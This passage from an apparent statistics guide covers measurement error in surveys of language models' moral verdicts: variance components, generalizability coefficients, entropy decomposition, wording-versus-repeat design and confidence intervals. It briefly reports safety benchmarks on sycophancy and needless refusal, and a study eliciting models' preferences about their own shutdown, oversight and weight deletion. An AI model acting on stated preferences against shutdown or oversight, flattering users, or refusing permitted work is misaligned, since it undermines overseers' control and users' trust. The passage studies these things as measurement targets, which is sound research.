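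Comparing many models does not reveal a bias that they all share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils went on to learn. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with those of expert observers. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error.

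### Estimating the components

The older method, analysis of variance, computes a mean square for each source, which is the variance of the relevant averages multiplied by the number of answers behind each average. A mean square contains the component of interest and some others, and subtraction separates them.

Suppose one model answers 20 dilemmas, each in five wordings, four times per wording, for 400 answers in all. With only one model, D also includes MD, and W includes MW. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Messing, lists the expected mean squares for a design like this. The numbers below are invented.

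| Source | Mean square | Expected value | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma | 1.11 | E + 4DW + 20D | (1.11 − 0.31)/20 = 0.040 |
| Wording | 0.27 | E + 4DW + 80W | (0.27 − 0.31)/80 = −0.0005 |
| Dilemma by wording | 0.31 | E + 4DW | (0.31 − 0.15)/4 = 0.040 |
| Repeats | 0.15 | E | 0.150 |

The negative estimate for wording means only that W is too small to detect with five wordings. Wording still changes verdicts on particular dilemmas (DW is 0.040), but the changes cancel out across the 20 dilemmas.

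Without repeats, the last two rows, MDW and E, cannot be estimated separately. Hardy and Kim had this problem with their highest-order interaction. The coefficient can sometimes still be calculated. In the example with 100 answers per model, where each of five wordings is used once, the error formula divides both MDW and E by 100, so their sum of 0.190 is enough to calculate the coefficient of 0.68. Predicting how the coefficient would change with more repeats requires separate estimates.

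Most researchers now use restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the variances that make the observed scores most probable, after allowing for the averages estimated from the same data. If every cell has the same number of answers and no estimate is negative, REML and analysis of variance give the same estimates, and in Kishore's data they matched to three decimals. REML also works when some ratings are missing. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, no variance component changed by more than 0.001.

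However, refusals fell overwhelmingly on the two dilemmas about a vet, and they made up most of the 4.3% of trials that Huang flagged as unusable. An analysis that drops refusals therefore gives little information about how models respond to those dilemmas. Scoring a refusal as 0, as the verdict rate does, keeps the cell in the analysis, but the variance components then describe variation in endorsement of the honest option and no longer separate dishonest verdicts from refusals.

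REML software usually reports zero where analysis of variance would give a negative variance estimate. Messing notes that such estimates are routine when the true component is small and recommends reporting them openly. An alternative is Bayesian estimation, which starts with a range of plausible values for each variance and updates it using the data, so a small component is reported as a range from zero to some upper limit instead of exactly zero.

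Having few levels of a facet limits the precision of its variance estimate more than having few repeats does. Even if the true rates under five wordings were known exactly, a 95% interval for the variance across the larger set they were sampled from would run from about a third of the estimate to eight times it, assuming normally distributed rates. With three levels, the upper limit is about 40 times the estimate. In Kishore's simulation, which had three models, the variance component for differences in the models' severity was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Extra repeats would not narrow this interval because they would not increase the number of models.

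### A coefficient somewhere between 0 and 0.88

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that split a task into several model calls or have the model check its own work. The study collected 60,112 scored answers.

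Gringras then asked whether a single safety score, averaged over all benchmarks and scaffolds, would rank the models reliably. The models were the object of measurement. Benchmarks correspond to the dilemmas in a moral survey, and scaffolds to the wordings. One model lacked results on one benchmark, so the main analysis used the other five models.

The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, so the error variance was about three times the variance between models. Under the assumption of normality used above, a composite with this coefficient would rank two models correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The interaction between model and benchmark was the largest component, accounting for 58.8% of the variance. Models that did well on one kind of safety often did less well on another.

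The 95% interval, though, ran from 0.000 to 0.879, or from guessing to about 89% correct. Gringras obtained it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing five models from the original five, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the coefficient for each set. A typical set contains only three or four different models, so the interval is rough. Other defensible analyses gave very different estimates: 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with REML and all six models, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions.

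The study had only five models, too few to estimate precisely how much models in general differ. Sampling noise is not the problem, since each combination of model, benchmark and scaffold had about 650 answers on average. Gringras concludes that the result does not support using one composite score to decide whether to release a model. That is a fair reading, but 0.251 does not prove that such a score is unreliable. A survey of moral verdicts that compares five or six models will have the same problem, however many dilemmas it contains.

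### Why the shares depend on the scale

The linear model adds effects on the scale of verdict rates, which suits averages of yes/no scores. But rates are bounded, so a rate of 95% can rise by only 5 percentage points, while a rate of 50% can move by up to 50 in either direction. Many statisticians therefore work with the log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which has no upper or lower limit. Rates of 50%, 90% and 99% have log-odds of 0, 2.2 and 4.6.

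The choice of scale can create or remove an interaction. Suppose a new wording adds 1 to the log-odds of every model. A model at 50% rises to 73%, and a model at 95% rises to 98%. On the log-odds scale, the wording has the same effect on both, so MW is zero. On the scale of rates, the effect is 23 points for one model and 3 for the other, so MW is positive.

Log-odds components are easier to read when converted to probabilities. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) analysed human answers to moral scenarios on the log-odds scale and found a standard deviation of 0.55 between participants and 1.25 between scenarios. People chose the rule-breaking action about 57% of the time in the basic version. Starting from that rate, a participant one standard deviation below or above the average would choose it about 43% or 70% of the time, respectively. For a scenario one standard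 deviation below or above the average, people would choose it about 27% or 82% of the time.

Messing shows how much the variance shares can depend on the scale used. Three judge models classified 141 answers to safety tests as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats. They rated 94% as safe. The interaction between item and judge accounted for 44% of the variance on the scale of rates, because the judges disagreed about which answers were unsafe. It accounted for 87% on the log-odds scale.

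The jump occurs partly because small differences in rates near 94% become large differences in log-odds. Going from 94% to 99% adds 1.8 to the log-odds, while going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4. It also occurs because sampling noise is defined differently on the two scales. On the rate scale, it is *p*(1 − *p*) and made up 28.5% of the variance. On the log-odds scale, statisticians by convention give it a fixed value of π²/3, or about 3.3, and it made up 1.8%.

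Those last two shares imply that the interaction between item and judge had a standard deviation of nearly 13 log-odds units. A rate of 99.99% has log-odds of only 9.2, so each judge must have given most items the same classification almost every time. The 87% therefore depends heavily on how the statistical model treats rates too close to 0 or 1 for eight repeats to measure, and the higher figure should not be taken as the true one.

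The interaction between item and judge is the largest component on both scales. Sampling noise is second on one scale but falls behind the interaction between item and wording on the other, although Messing says that the ranking of the components stays the same. For moral verdicts, the scale of rates is the better choice when a study reports average rates, because the error formulas then apply directly. Log-odds are more useful for comparing the effect of a wording on dilemmas with very different rates. A study that reports a share such as "wording accounts for 20% of the variance" should also state the scale and the average rate.

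### The classifier as another facet

When models answer in their own words, a person, a matching rule or a judge model has to extract the verdict from each answer. This classifier is also a facet, because another acceptable classifier might have extracted a different verdict from the same answer.

A study with one classifier cannot estimate how much variance the classifier contributes. If the classifier misreads one model's style, it changes that model's score under every wording, and the error becomes part of M. Separating the two requires at least two classifiers to score the same answers, but no further calls to the models under test. The linear model then gains terms such as C for differences in classifiers' overall leniency, MC for classifiers that favour certain models, and DC for disagreements about certain dilemmas.

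How much this matters depends on what the classifier is labeling. Huang's two judge models never assigned opposite verdicts to the 22,471 answers in which both found a commitment. All 159 disagreements were about whether an answer committed to an option. Classifying the reasons behind a verdict is harder. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the moral rationales in models' answers and checked a sample against human labels. About 85% of Gemini's labels were correct, and it found about 86% of the rationales that people had found.

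Crude rules can be much worse. Gringras calculated that a keyword-based refusal classifier would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. More capable judges also do not necessarily agree more. In one of Messing's comparisons, the item-by-judge interaction accounted for 60.6% of the variance for three leading closed models and 28.3% for three open ones.

### Splitting entropy instead of variance

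Scherrer and colleagues separated the sources of variation in another way. They surveyed 28 models on 1,367 scenarios, of which 687 had a clearly better option and 680 were ambiguous. They presented each scenario in six question forms, combining three templates with two option orders. Depending on the template, they asked the model to answer A or B, repeat its preferred option, or state whether it preferred the first option to the second. They drew ten answers per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones, at temperature 1.

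Scherrer and colleagues' main quantity, the marginal action likelihood, is the average rate at which a model chooses an action across the six question forms. This is the universe score of one model on one dilemma. They gave the forms equal weight, but they stress that the analyst has to choose the weights and that other choices can lead to different conclusions.

They measured uncertainty with entropy, which for a rate *p* is

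H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

For a yes/no verdict it runs from 0 to 1 bit. The total entropy is that of the average rate. It divides into two parts, much as variance does:

total entropy = average entropy within forms + divergence between forms.

The divergence measures how far the answers to each form depart from the pooled answers, averaged over forms. For a form with rate *p* and a pooled rate *q*, the departure is *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). This expands to −H(*p*) − *p* log₂ *q* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *q*). Averaging over forms replaces each *p* in the last two terms with *q*, so those terms sum to H(*q*). The result is the total entropy, H(*q*), minus the average of the within-form entropies, H(*p*).

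Suppose a model endorses honesty at a rate of 0.9 under one form and 0.1 under another. The average rate is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each form alone has an entropy of 0.469, which leaves 0.531 for the divergence:

1 = 0.469 + 0.531.

The variance of the same answers is 0.25, of which 0.09 is within forms and 0.16 is between forms. The between-form share is 64% by variance but 53% by entropy, so it again depends on the scale. A model with a rate of 0.5 under both forms would also have a total entropy of 1 bit, but all of it would be within forms.

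The split let Scherrer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertain model. On the clear scenarios, three of OpenAI's smallest models answered confidently under each question form, but their answers changed from form to form. The smallest models from Google and BigScience answered consistently across forms, but with low confidence under each one.

The consistency score is 1 minus the divergence, and Scherrer and colleagues set the threshold for a consistent model at 0.6. This threshold is lenient, because a model that endorsed an action 85% of the time under half the forms and 15% under the other half would pass with a score of 0.61, even though its usual verdict reverses between the two halves.

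Small samples push the score the other way, because entropy calculated from a few answers is too low on average, and the shortfall is larger within forms than in the pooled answers. A model with a true rate of 0.5 under all six forms has no divergence, but the calculation would give about 0.14 bits on average with five answers per form and about 0.06 with ten. Scherrer and colleagues used the observed rates without a correction, so part of the inconsistency they measured on close calls is sampling noise.

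The divergence also pools the effects of template and option order. Suppose a model's rate is 0.9 with the honest option first and 0.1 with it second, under all three templates. The between-form variance of 0.16 comes entirely from order. If the third template instead reverses the pattern, giving 0.1 with the honest option first and 0.9 with it second, the entropy figures don't change, because the six rates are the same. In the linear model, however, the variance from order falls to 0.018 and the variance from the interaction between template and order rises to 0.142. Scherrer and colleagues used every template in both orders, so their data would support separate estimates of these effects.

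## How many wordings and repeats a stable estimate needs

For one model and one dilemma, a researcher can work out how many wordings and repeats to use from the variance between wordings and the average variance between repeats of the same wording, *p*(1 − *p*).

### The variance of an average over wordings

Suppose a researcher draws *V* wordings at random from the acceptable set and sends each one *R* times. The observed rate for a single wording misses the overall average for two reasons. The wording's true rate differs from the average, which contributes the between-wording variance, and *R* repeats measure that true rate imperfectly, which contributes the within-wording variance divided by *R*. These errors are independent from one wording to the next, so averaging over *V* wordings divides both by *V*:

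variance of the average = between/*V* + within/(*VR*).

The number of repeats appears only in the second term. In Dana's dilemma about the altered exam mark, the between-wording variance was 0.0562 and the within-wording variance was 0.184. With 500 calls, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | Between part | Within part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wordings, 100 repeats | 0.0112 | 0.0004 | 0.108 |
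| 20 wordings, 25 repeats | 0.0028 | 0.0004 | 0.056 |
| 100 wordings, 5 repeats | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.030 |
| 500 wordings, 1 repeat | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.022 |

The within part is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of calls, so all of the improvement comes from using more wordings.

With five wordings, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.0562/5), or 0.106, however many times each wording is repeated. The 500 calls already come within 0.002 of that minimum. With one wording, the minimum is 0.237. Sending 20 wordings once each gives a standard error of 0.110, so 20 calls estimate the average almost as precisely as 500 calls spread over five wordings.

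*Beyond the Singular* (2025) makes the same division for tests of ability and also finds that extra answers shrink only the within-prompt part of the variance. But it uses "prompt" to mean a question on the test, so its advice is about how many questions to use, not how many wordings.

The formula assumes that the wordings are independent draws. If a researcher makes 500 wordings by slightly editing five base versions, the precision will be closer to that of the first row than the last. With only one repeat per wording, the researcher also cannot separate wording variance from sampling noise.

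### When a new wording costs more than a call

Running each wording once would be the best design for estimating the average if new wordings took no effort to produce. But someone has to write each one and check that the question is still the same, which usually takes more effort than another call to the model.

Let *c* be the cost of one checked wording, measured in calls. Each wording then costs *c* + *R* in total, so a given budget pays for budget/(*c* + *R*) wordings. Putting this number in place of *V* gives

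variance = (between + within/*R*)(*c* + *R*)/budget.

Multiplying out the brackets produces four terms, of which only two depend on *R*: between × *R*, which grows with more repeats, and within × *c*/*R*, which shrinks. The product of these two terms does not depend on *R*, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at

*R* = √(*c* × within/between).

For Dana's dilemma, the ratio of within-wording variance to between-wording variance is 0.184/0.0562, or about 3.27. If a checked wording costs as much as 100 calls, the best number of repeats per wording is √(100 × 3.27), or about 18. The table shows what a budget worth 5,000 calls would buy at that price.

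| Repeats per wording | Wordings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 47 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.041 |
| 18 | 42 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 33 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.048 |

Any number of repeats from 5 to 50 works nearly as well as 18, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are enough. An even number is convenient because half of the repeats can use each option order.

The cost ratio also depends on how many models the study tests. If ten models answer the same wordings, the cost of checking those wordings is split ten ways, so the ratio falls from 100 to 10 and the best number of repeats falls from 18 to about 6. A survey of many models should therefore use more wordings and fewer repeats than a study of one model.

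### What extra repeats add to a larger design

The same reasoning applies to generalizability coefficients. Kishore used the variance components from the simulated ratings of written requests to predict the coefficient for designs of different sizes.

| Versions of the scoring guide | Models | Runs | Ratings per request | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
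| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Four ratings from two versions and two models give a much more stable estimate than five ratings from one version and one model. Based on Kishore's variance components, unlimited runs of a single version and model would raise the coefficient only to 0.80. Going from 12 ratings to 60 adds 0.01.

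This simulation treats the models as raters, but in a moral survey they are usually what the researcher wants to study, and averaging GPT's verdicts with Claude's doesn't show how either one judges. If the calculation treats one model as fixed, so that its peculiarities count as signal, Kishore's components give a coefficient of 0.84 for one run of one wording, 0.90 for five runs of that wording, and 0.96 for one run of each of four wordings. Spreading the calls over several wordings still raises the coefficient more than repeating one wording, although repeats help more than before.

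Real data show similar returns. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* calculated the precision of 360 possible designs for its safety benchmark. A design with three wordings of the instructions and three judges had a standard error 49% lower than one with a single wording, judge and run, but required nine times as many judgments. A design with five wordings, three judges and eight runs required 120 times as many judgments as the basic design and reduced the error by only another 5%.

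Messing also compared ways of using a fixed budget on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. Asking every question three times in one wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan based on the variance components. That plan added new questions first, because they accounted for most of the variance, and new wordings once the pool of 200 questions ran out. Asking each question once in a single wording was about as accurate until the questions ran out. After that, its error stopped falling, and at the largest budgets it was about twice that of the plan that added wordings.

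### Five ways of asking models about their own treatment

Hung (2026) applied this kind of calculation to preferences in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes that concern their own treatment, including shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. The reliability of the answers matters in practice because Anthropic had committed in November 2025 to question its models about such matters before retiring them, and to publish the answers.

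Hung used five formats:

- a choice between two described states of affairs
- a game in which the model collects points until a stated cost, graded in numbers, becomes too high
- the same game with the cost graded in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome the model would trade for another
- a prediction of which of two outcomes the model would choose.

Each model was tested five times on every outcome in every format, at temperature 1 with reasoning turned on. This took 11,400 calls because some formats need several answers per score. Each round of calls covered the whole design once before the next began, so running out of budget would have reduced the number of repeats instead of leaving gaps throughout the data.

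The main analysis needed a score in every cell, so it excluded three models. Hermes 3, a retrained version of Llama, gave usable answers to only 37.1% of calls, often because it reached the length limit. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the time and, in the trading format, gave exactly zero for every scored item. Llama 3.1 70B also had missing scores. The results therefore cover only GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and not Claude, whose developer made the commitment.

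Hung's object of measurement was a model's profile across the outcomes, so the signal is the model-by-outcome component.

| Source | Variance component |
|---|---|
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 |
| Model by format by outcome | 0.1963 |
| Repeats | 0.3279 |

In the first two rows, 87.6% of the variance depends on the format. Some of this would appear even if the format had no effect, because the formats are imprecise, some more than others. Hung simulated 200 studies with no format effect, and the share attributed to format averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

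With five formats and five repeats, the coefficient is

0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348.

With one format and one repeat, the estimate's reliability is 0.051. With five formats and five repeats, it is 0.348. Doubling the repeats raises it to 0.378, while doubling the formats instead raises it to 0.516. With only five formats, no number of repeats would raise it above 0.42.

A coefficient of 0.348 means a ratio of signal to error of 0.348/0.652, or 0.534. A coefficient of 0.80 requires a ratio of 0.80/0.20, or 4, which is 7.5 times as high. With five repeats per format, as now, error variance falls in proportion to the number of formats, so the study would need 7.5 times as many formats, or about 38 instead of 5.

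This figure is very uncertain. Under the usual assumption that scores are normally distributed, Hung's variance components and degrees of freedom give a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.58 for the coefficient, so the number of formats needed could be anywhere from about 15 to several hundred.

Some of the five formats were also closely related, so the five were not independent draws from a large set. Averaged over models, the outcome scores from the choice and prediction formats correlated at 0.99, and those from the two points games at 0.86. The choice format correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical game and at −0.29 with the verbal one. Five formats with such similar pairs give less information than five unrelated ones. Adding more choice questions would not help much, and 38 truly different ways of eliciting a preference may not exist.

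Another weakness is that Hung rescaled the scores so that every model had the same spread in every format. Gemini gave exactly zero in 96% of its answers in the trading format, so the rescaling stretched its few nonzero answers to match the spread of the other models' scores. The rescaling probably exaggerates the format effect somewhat, but it cannot explain most of it, because the 87.6% figure stayed above 78% when Hung removed any one model and above 81% when Hung removed any one format.

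The study concerns what models prefer for themselves rather than what they judge to be right, and it held wording constant. Its formats also differ far more than two paraphrases of Dana's dilemma do. The invented honesty survey is a fairer comparison. Its profile signal was 0.030, the interaction between model, dilemma and wording was 0.040, and the sampling noise was 0.150. A quarter of the signal is 0.0075, so with five repeats, a coefficient of 0.80 would require (0.040 + 0.150/5)/0.0075 wordings, or about ten. Hung's 38 is a reason for caution about switching between kinds of question, but researchers should not take it as a target for the number of paraphrases.

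### Rules of thumb

Published recommendations range from two wordings to 30 repeats, partly because they count different things.

The smallest numbers are for pilot studies. Messing's April 2026 version suggests 30 items, two wordings and three repeats, which makes 180 calls. A larger pilot has 30 items, three wordings and five repeats, or 450 calls. A study that uses judge models should include at least two of them. With 30 dilemmas, two wordings give a fair estimate of how much wording changes verdicts on particular dilemmas, because each dilemma provides a separate comparison. But they give almost no information about effects that a wording has on all dilemmas at once. The 95% interval for the variance of those shared effects would run from one fifth to about a thousand times the estimate.

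A pilot can show which change would reduce the error most, even when its estimates are rough. In Messing's simulations under standard settings, the calculation always identified that change. Messing nevertheless treats the method as a diagnostic tool, because the result depends on which wordings and judges the pilot includes.

Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases, mainly to stabilise the estimate of wording variance. With six wordings, the 95% interval for that variance runs from 0.4 to 6 times the estimate, and with ten it runs from 0.5 to 3.3 times. Both are clearly better than three or four wordings, but neither guarantees a precise verdict rate. In Dana's dilemma, the standard error of that rate could not fall below 0.097 with six wordings or 0.075 with ten.

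Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, measured how much models' answers changed with a question's politeness, punctuation, length or form. They used 16 different factual questions, not 16 wordings of one question. They chose this number by repeatedly drawing between 4 and 128 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and looking for where their estimate of the spread between questions stabilized. Five of their six measures levelled off by 16 questions.

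In a moral survey, the number of dilemmas corresponds to Omar and colleagues' 16. They ran the models at temperature 0, so their result doesn't show how many repeats are needed. They warn that rare or extreme failures may require larger samples. If one dilemma in 50 reverses under rewording, a random set of 16 will include no such dilemma about 72% of the time.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) found in a case study that its estimates of how models behaved settled after about 20 samples per question, and it used 30 to be safe. Estimates that appear settled can still have a good deal of error. At a verdict rate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.11 with 20 repeats and 0.09 with 30. Either is small enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.9, but not from 0.6.

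*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of wording as random and estimates from the data how many new wordings a particular evaluation needs. This takes more work than using a fixed number, but it can adapt to the model and the questions.

### Why no number holds for every dilemma

In an invented example, three models each endorse reporting the colleague at an average rate of 0.5 across wordings, and a researcher wants a standard error of 0.05.

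- Model A has a rate of 0.5 under every wording. The researcher needs 100 calls, and it makes no difference how many wordings they use.
- Model B always recommends reporting under half of the wordings and never under the other half. Repeats are useless, and the researcher needs 100 wordings.
- Model C has a rate of 0.8 under half of the wordings and 0.2 under the other half. The between-wording variance is 0.09 and the within-wording variance 0.16, so the researcher could use 100 wordings once each or 49 wordings five times each.

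One answer to each of 100 wordings is enough for all three models. If the *V* wordings are independent random draws, the standard error of the average is never more than 0.5/√*V*, however the variance is divided among its sources. A researcher who can easily produce 100 varied wordings therefore needs no pilot to estimate an average with a standard error of at most 0.05. But the researcher could not tell from those 100 answers which of the three models produced them.

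Most dilemmas need far fewer calls than this worst case. If a model almost always gives the same verdict under every wording, a handful of answers is enough to estimate how often it gives that verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts were unstable mainly in morally ambiguous cases, so the number of calls that suits an average dilemma will be more than clear cases need and too few for close ones.

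Hung's results for individual outcomes vary just as widely. On human oversight, three formats with five repeats each would be enough to compare models with a coefficient above 0.80. Shutdown would need about 46 formats. On four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights, Hung detected no difference between models that held across formats, so the number of formats needed cannot be calculated.

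The best design also depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) studies how to measure a model's consistency across repeats of the same prompt, which requires more than one answer per prompt. Nowak derived an upper limit on the error and found that this limit is smallest when the number of prompts and the number of repeats both grow with the square root of the budget. With 500 calls, that suggests about 22 prompts with 22 repeats each, whereas asking each of 500 wordings once was best for estimating Dana's average.

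*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) considers a researcher who tests only some of the items in a fixed benchmark. The error from differences between items shrinks as more of them are tested and disappears when all of them are. A researcher drawing conclusions only about a fixed set of 50 dilemmas should therefore try to use all 50 before adding repeats. The paper divides the noise from individual calls into a linear part, which depends only on the total number of calls, and a quadratic part, which falls when each item has more repeats. The best split between items and repeats depends on the size of these parts and on how much the items differ.

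### Giving more calls to the harder dilemmas

A survey can give some dilemmas more calls than others. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, proposes Neyman allocation, a method from survey sampling. Each question receives calls in proportion to the standard deviation of its answers across versions of the question. Researchers don't know these standard deviations in advance, so they first estimate them from a small, equal number of calls per question, then divide the remaining calls according to the estimates.

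Suppose a survey has two dilemmas and 120 calls, and each call uses a new wording. Answers to the first dilemma have a standard deviation of 0.5 and answers to the second 0.1. Neyman allocation gives the first dilemma 100 calls and the second 20, so the average over both dilemmas has a standard error of 0.027. Splitting the calls evenly gives a standard error of 0.033.

The gain is modest, and a poor pilot can reverse it. If the pilot produces identical answers to the first dilemma, that dilemma's estimated standard deviation is zero and it gets no further calls. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work by Cai and Rafi showing that noise from a small pilot can make such an allocation less efficient than an even split. It also describes methods that update the allocation as answers arrive, which reduces the effect of an unlucky start. A simpler safeguard is to set a minimum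 number of calls for every dilemma and use the estimates to allocate only the remaining calls.

### Borrowing strength across prompts

All of these designs treat each wording's results separately. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which uses the answers to one prompt template to improve the estimates for others. The method is meant to estimate how a model's accuracy on a benchmark varies over a large, fixed set of templates without running every template on every question.

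PromptEval first selects a small share of the possible pairs of template and question. The selection is balanced, so each template meets about the same number of questions and each question about the same number of templates. It then fits a statistical model to the right and wrong answers. The simplest version is the Rasch model from educational testing:

log-odds of a correct answer = template score − question difficulty.

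For a template with a score of 0.4, a question of difficulty −1.0 has log-odds of 1.4, or an 80% chance of a correct answer. A question of difficulty 0.9 has log-odds of −0.5, or a 38% chance. PromptEval uses the fitted scores to predict the result for every template-question pair that the study did not run. It then averages the observed answers and the predictions to estimate each template's accuracy, and uses these estimates to calculate the median and other points of the distribution.

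The method works because it estimates template scores and question difficulties together from all the data. If one template happens to be paired with mostly easy questions, its raw accuracy will be too high. The method corrects for this by using results from other templates to estimate how easy those questions are.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 templates using only as many answers as it takes to run two templates in full. Often 200 answers were enough to estimate the middle of the distribution, but scores for the best and worst templates were harder to estimate. Including information about the templates' text improved the estimates, since similar templates tend to perform alike.

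A moral survey could use the same method by scoring whether an answer endorses the designated option instead of whether it is correct. The templates would have to fit every dilemma, because answers about other dilemmas can't help estimate the effect of a wording written for only one.

The Rasch model also assumes that a template shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every question. Moral verdicts often violate this assumption. In the earlier invented example with 20 dilemmas and five wordings, the overall effect of wording was too small to detect, but the interaction between dilemma and wording had a variance of 0.040. A Rasch model fitted to those answers would correctly estimate similar averages for the five templates. But it would also predict nearly the same verdict rate for Sam's case under all of them, when the true rates typically differed by 20 points or more. In Maia Polo and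 colleagues' own data, the choice of template similarly made little difference to a model's accuracy across MMLU as a whole, but within a single subject the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart.

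## Confidence intervals that include wording and order

A procedure for computing 95% confidence intervals should capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of a study. Its coverage is the share of repetitions in which it actually does. In a moral survey, a repetition could mean sending the same prompts again, writing new wordings of the same dilemma, or choosing new dilemmas of the same kind. Each adds a different amount of variation, so each needs its own interval.

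### One dilemma, three intervals

In Dana's dilemma about the altered exam mark, the rates for reporting the colleague were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 across five wordings with 100 repeats each. The average is 0.64.

| The result should apply to | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Wording 1 only | 0.90 ± 0.06 |
| These five wordings | 0.64 ± 0.04 |
| Any acceptable wording | 0.64 ± 0.30 |

The first interval uses the standard error for 100 answers, √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, multiplied by 1.96. An analyst who used only this wording would report a range of 0.84 to 0.96, which is correctly calculated for this one prompt but excludes the average of 0.64.

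The second interval is calculated from all 500 answers pooled together, with a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36/500) = 0.021. This standard error measures how much the average would vary if the researcher sent the same five prompts again.

The third interval is based on the rates for the five wordings, which are treated as a sample. The rates have a variance of 0.058, so the standard error of their average is √(0.058/5) = 0.108. This variance includes sampling noise, which does not need to be subtracted because the average of the observed rates contains it too. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five rates give only a rough estimate of the variance. It comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of wordings. The interval runs from 0.34 to 0.94, so the average could be above or below one half.

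An analyst cannot compute the third kind of interval from the data of a study with only one wording. If the analyst took the between-wording variance of 0.056 from another study, the margin around 0.90 would be ±0.47.

### Correcting the pooled interval

Another way to include wording is to multiply the pooled margin by the square root of the design effect, a measure from survey statistics. The design effect is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where *n* is the number of answers per wording and ρ is the share of a single answer's variance that comes from wording. In Dana's case, ρ is 0.056/(0.056 + 0.184), or about 0.23, which gives a design effect of about 24. The 500 answers give about as precise an estimate as 21 answers that each use a new wording. Multiplying the pooled margin by √24 gives ±0.21, which is narrower than ±0.30 because it still uses the multiplier of 1.96.

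Didenko and colleagues faced the same problem with 225 scenarios, each answered 30 times. At temperature 0, the answers to a scenario were nearly always the same, so treating all 6,750 as independent observations would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. They also cite the economists Cameron and Miller, who say that standard cluster corrections need at least about 50 clusters, far more than the five wordings here.

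*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tests the design-effect correction on benchmarks with several variants of each source problem. The corrected intervals covered the true score too rarely when the score was the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. With ten sources and ten variants of each, the widened 95% intervals covered it only 76% of the time. One likely reason is that the pilot study was too small to estimate ρ well for this score. A larger pilot raised coverage to 82%. A moral survey would have the same problem if it measured whether a model ever recommends an action in 16 answers.

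### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the observed one and recalculating the result each time. The middle 95% of the results form the percentile interval. Redrawing individual answers from the pool of 500 would give ±0.04 again, because it ignores which wording each answer came from.

A cluster bootstrap draws whole wordings instead. Each new dataset contains five wordings drawn with replacement, with all 100 answers for each, so one wording may appear twice and another not at all. For Dana's dilemma, the percentile interval is 0.44 to 0.82, much narrower than the t interval of 0.34 to 0.94. If wording rates follow a normal distribution, a bootstrap with five wordings has only about 85% coverage.

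With three wordings, the 95% percentile interval runs from the lowest observed rate to the highest. All three draws pick the lowest wording in 1 of 27 resamples (3.7%), which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, and the same is true of the highest wording. If each wording's rate is equally likely to fall above or below the true average, all three fall on the same side a quarter of the time. The interval then misses the true average, so its coverage is 75%.

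A multilevel bootstrap resamples wordings first and then resamples the answers within each one. The second step makes almost no difference with 100 repeats, but with few repeats it counts sampling noise twice, because the observed rates already contain that noise.

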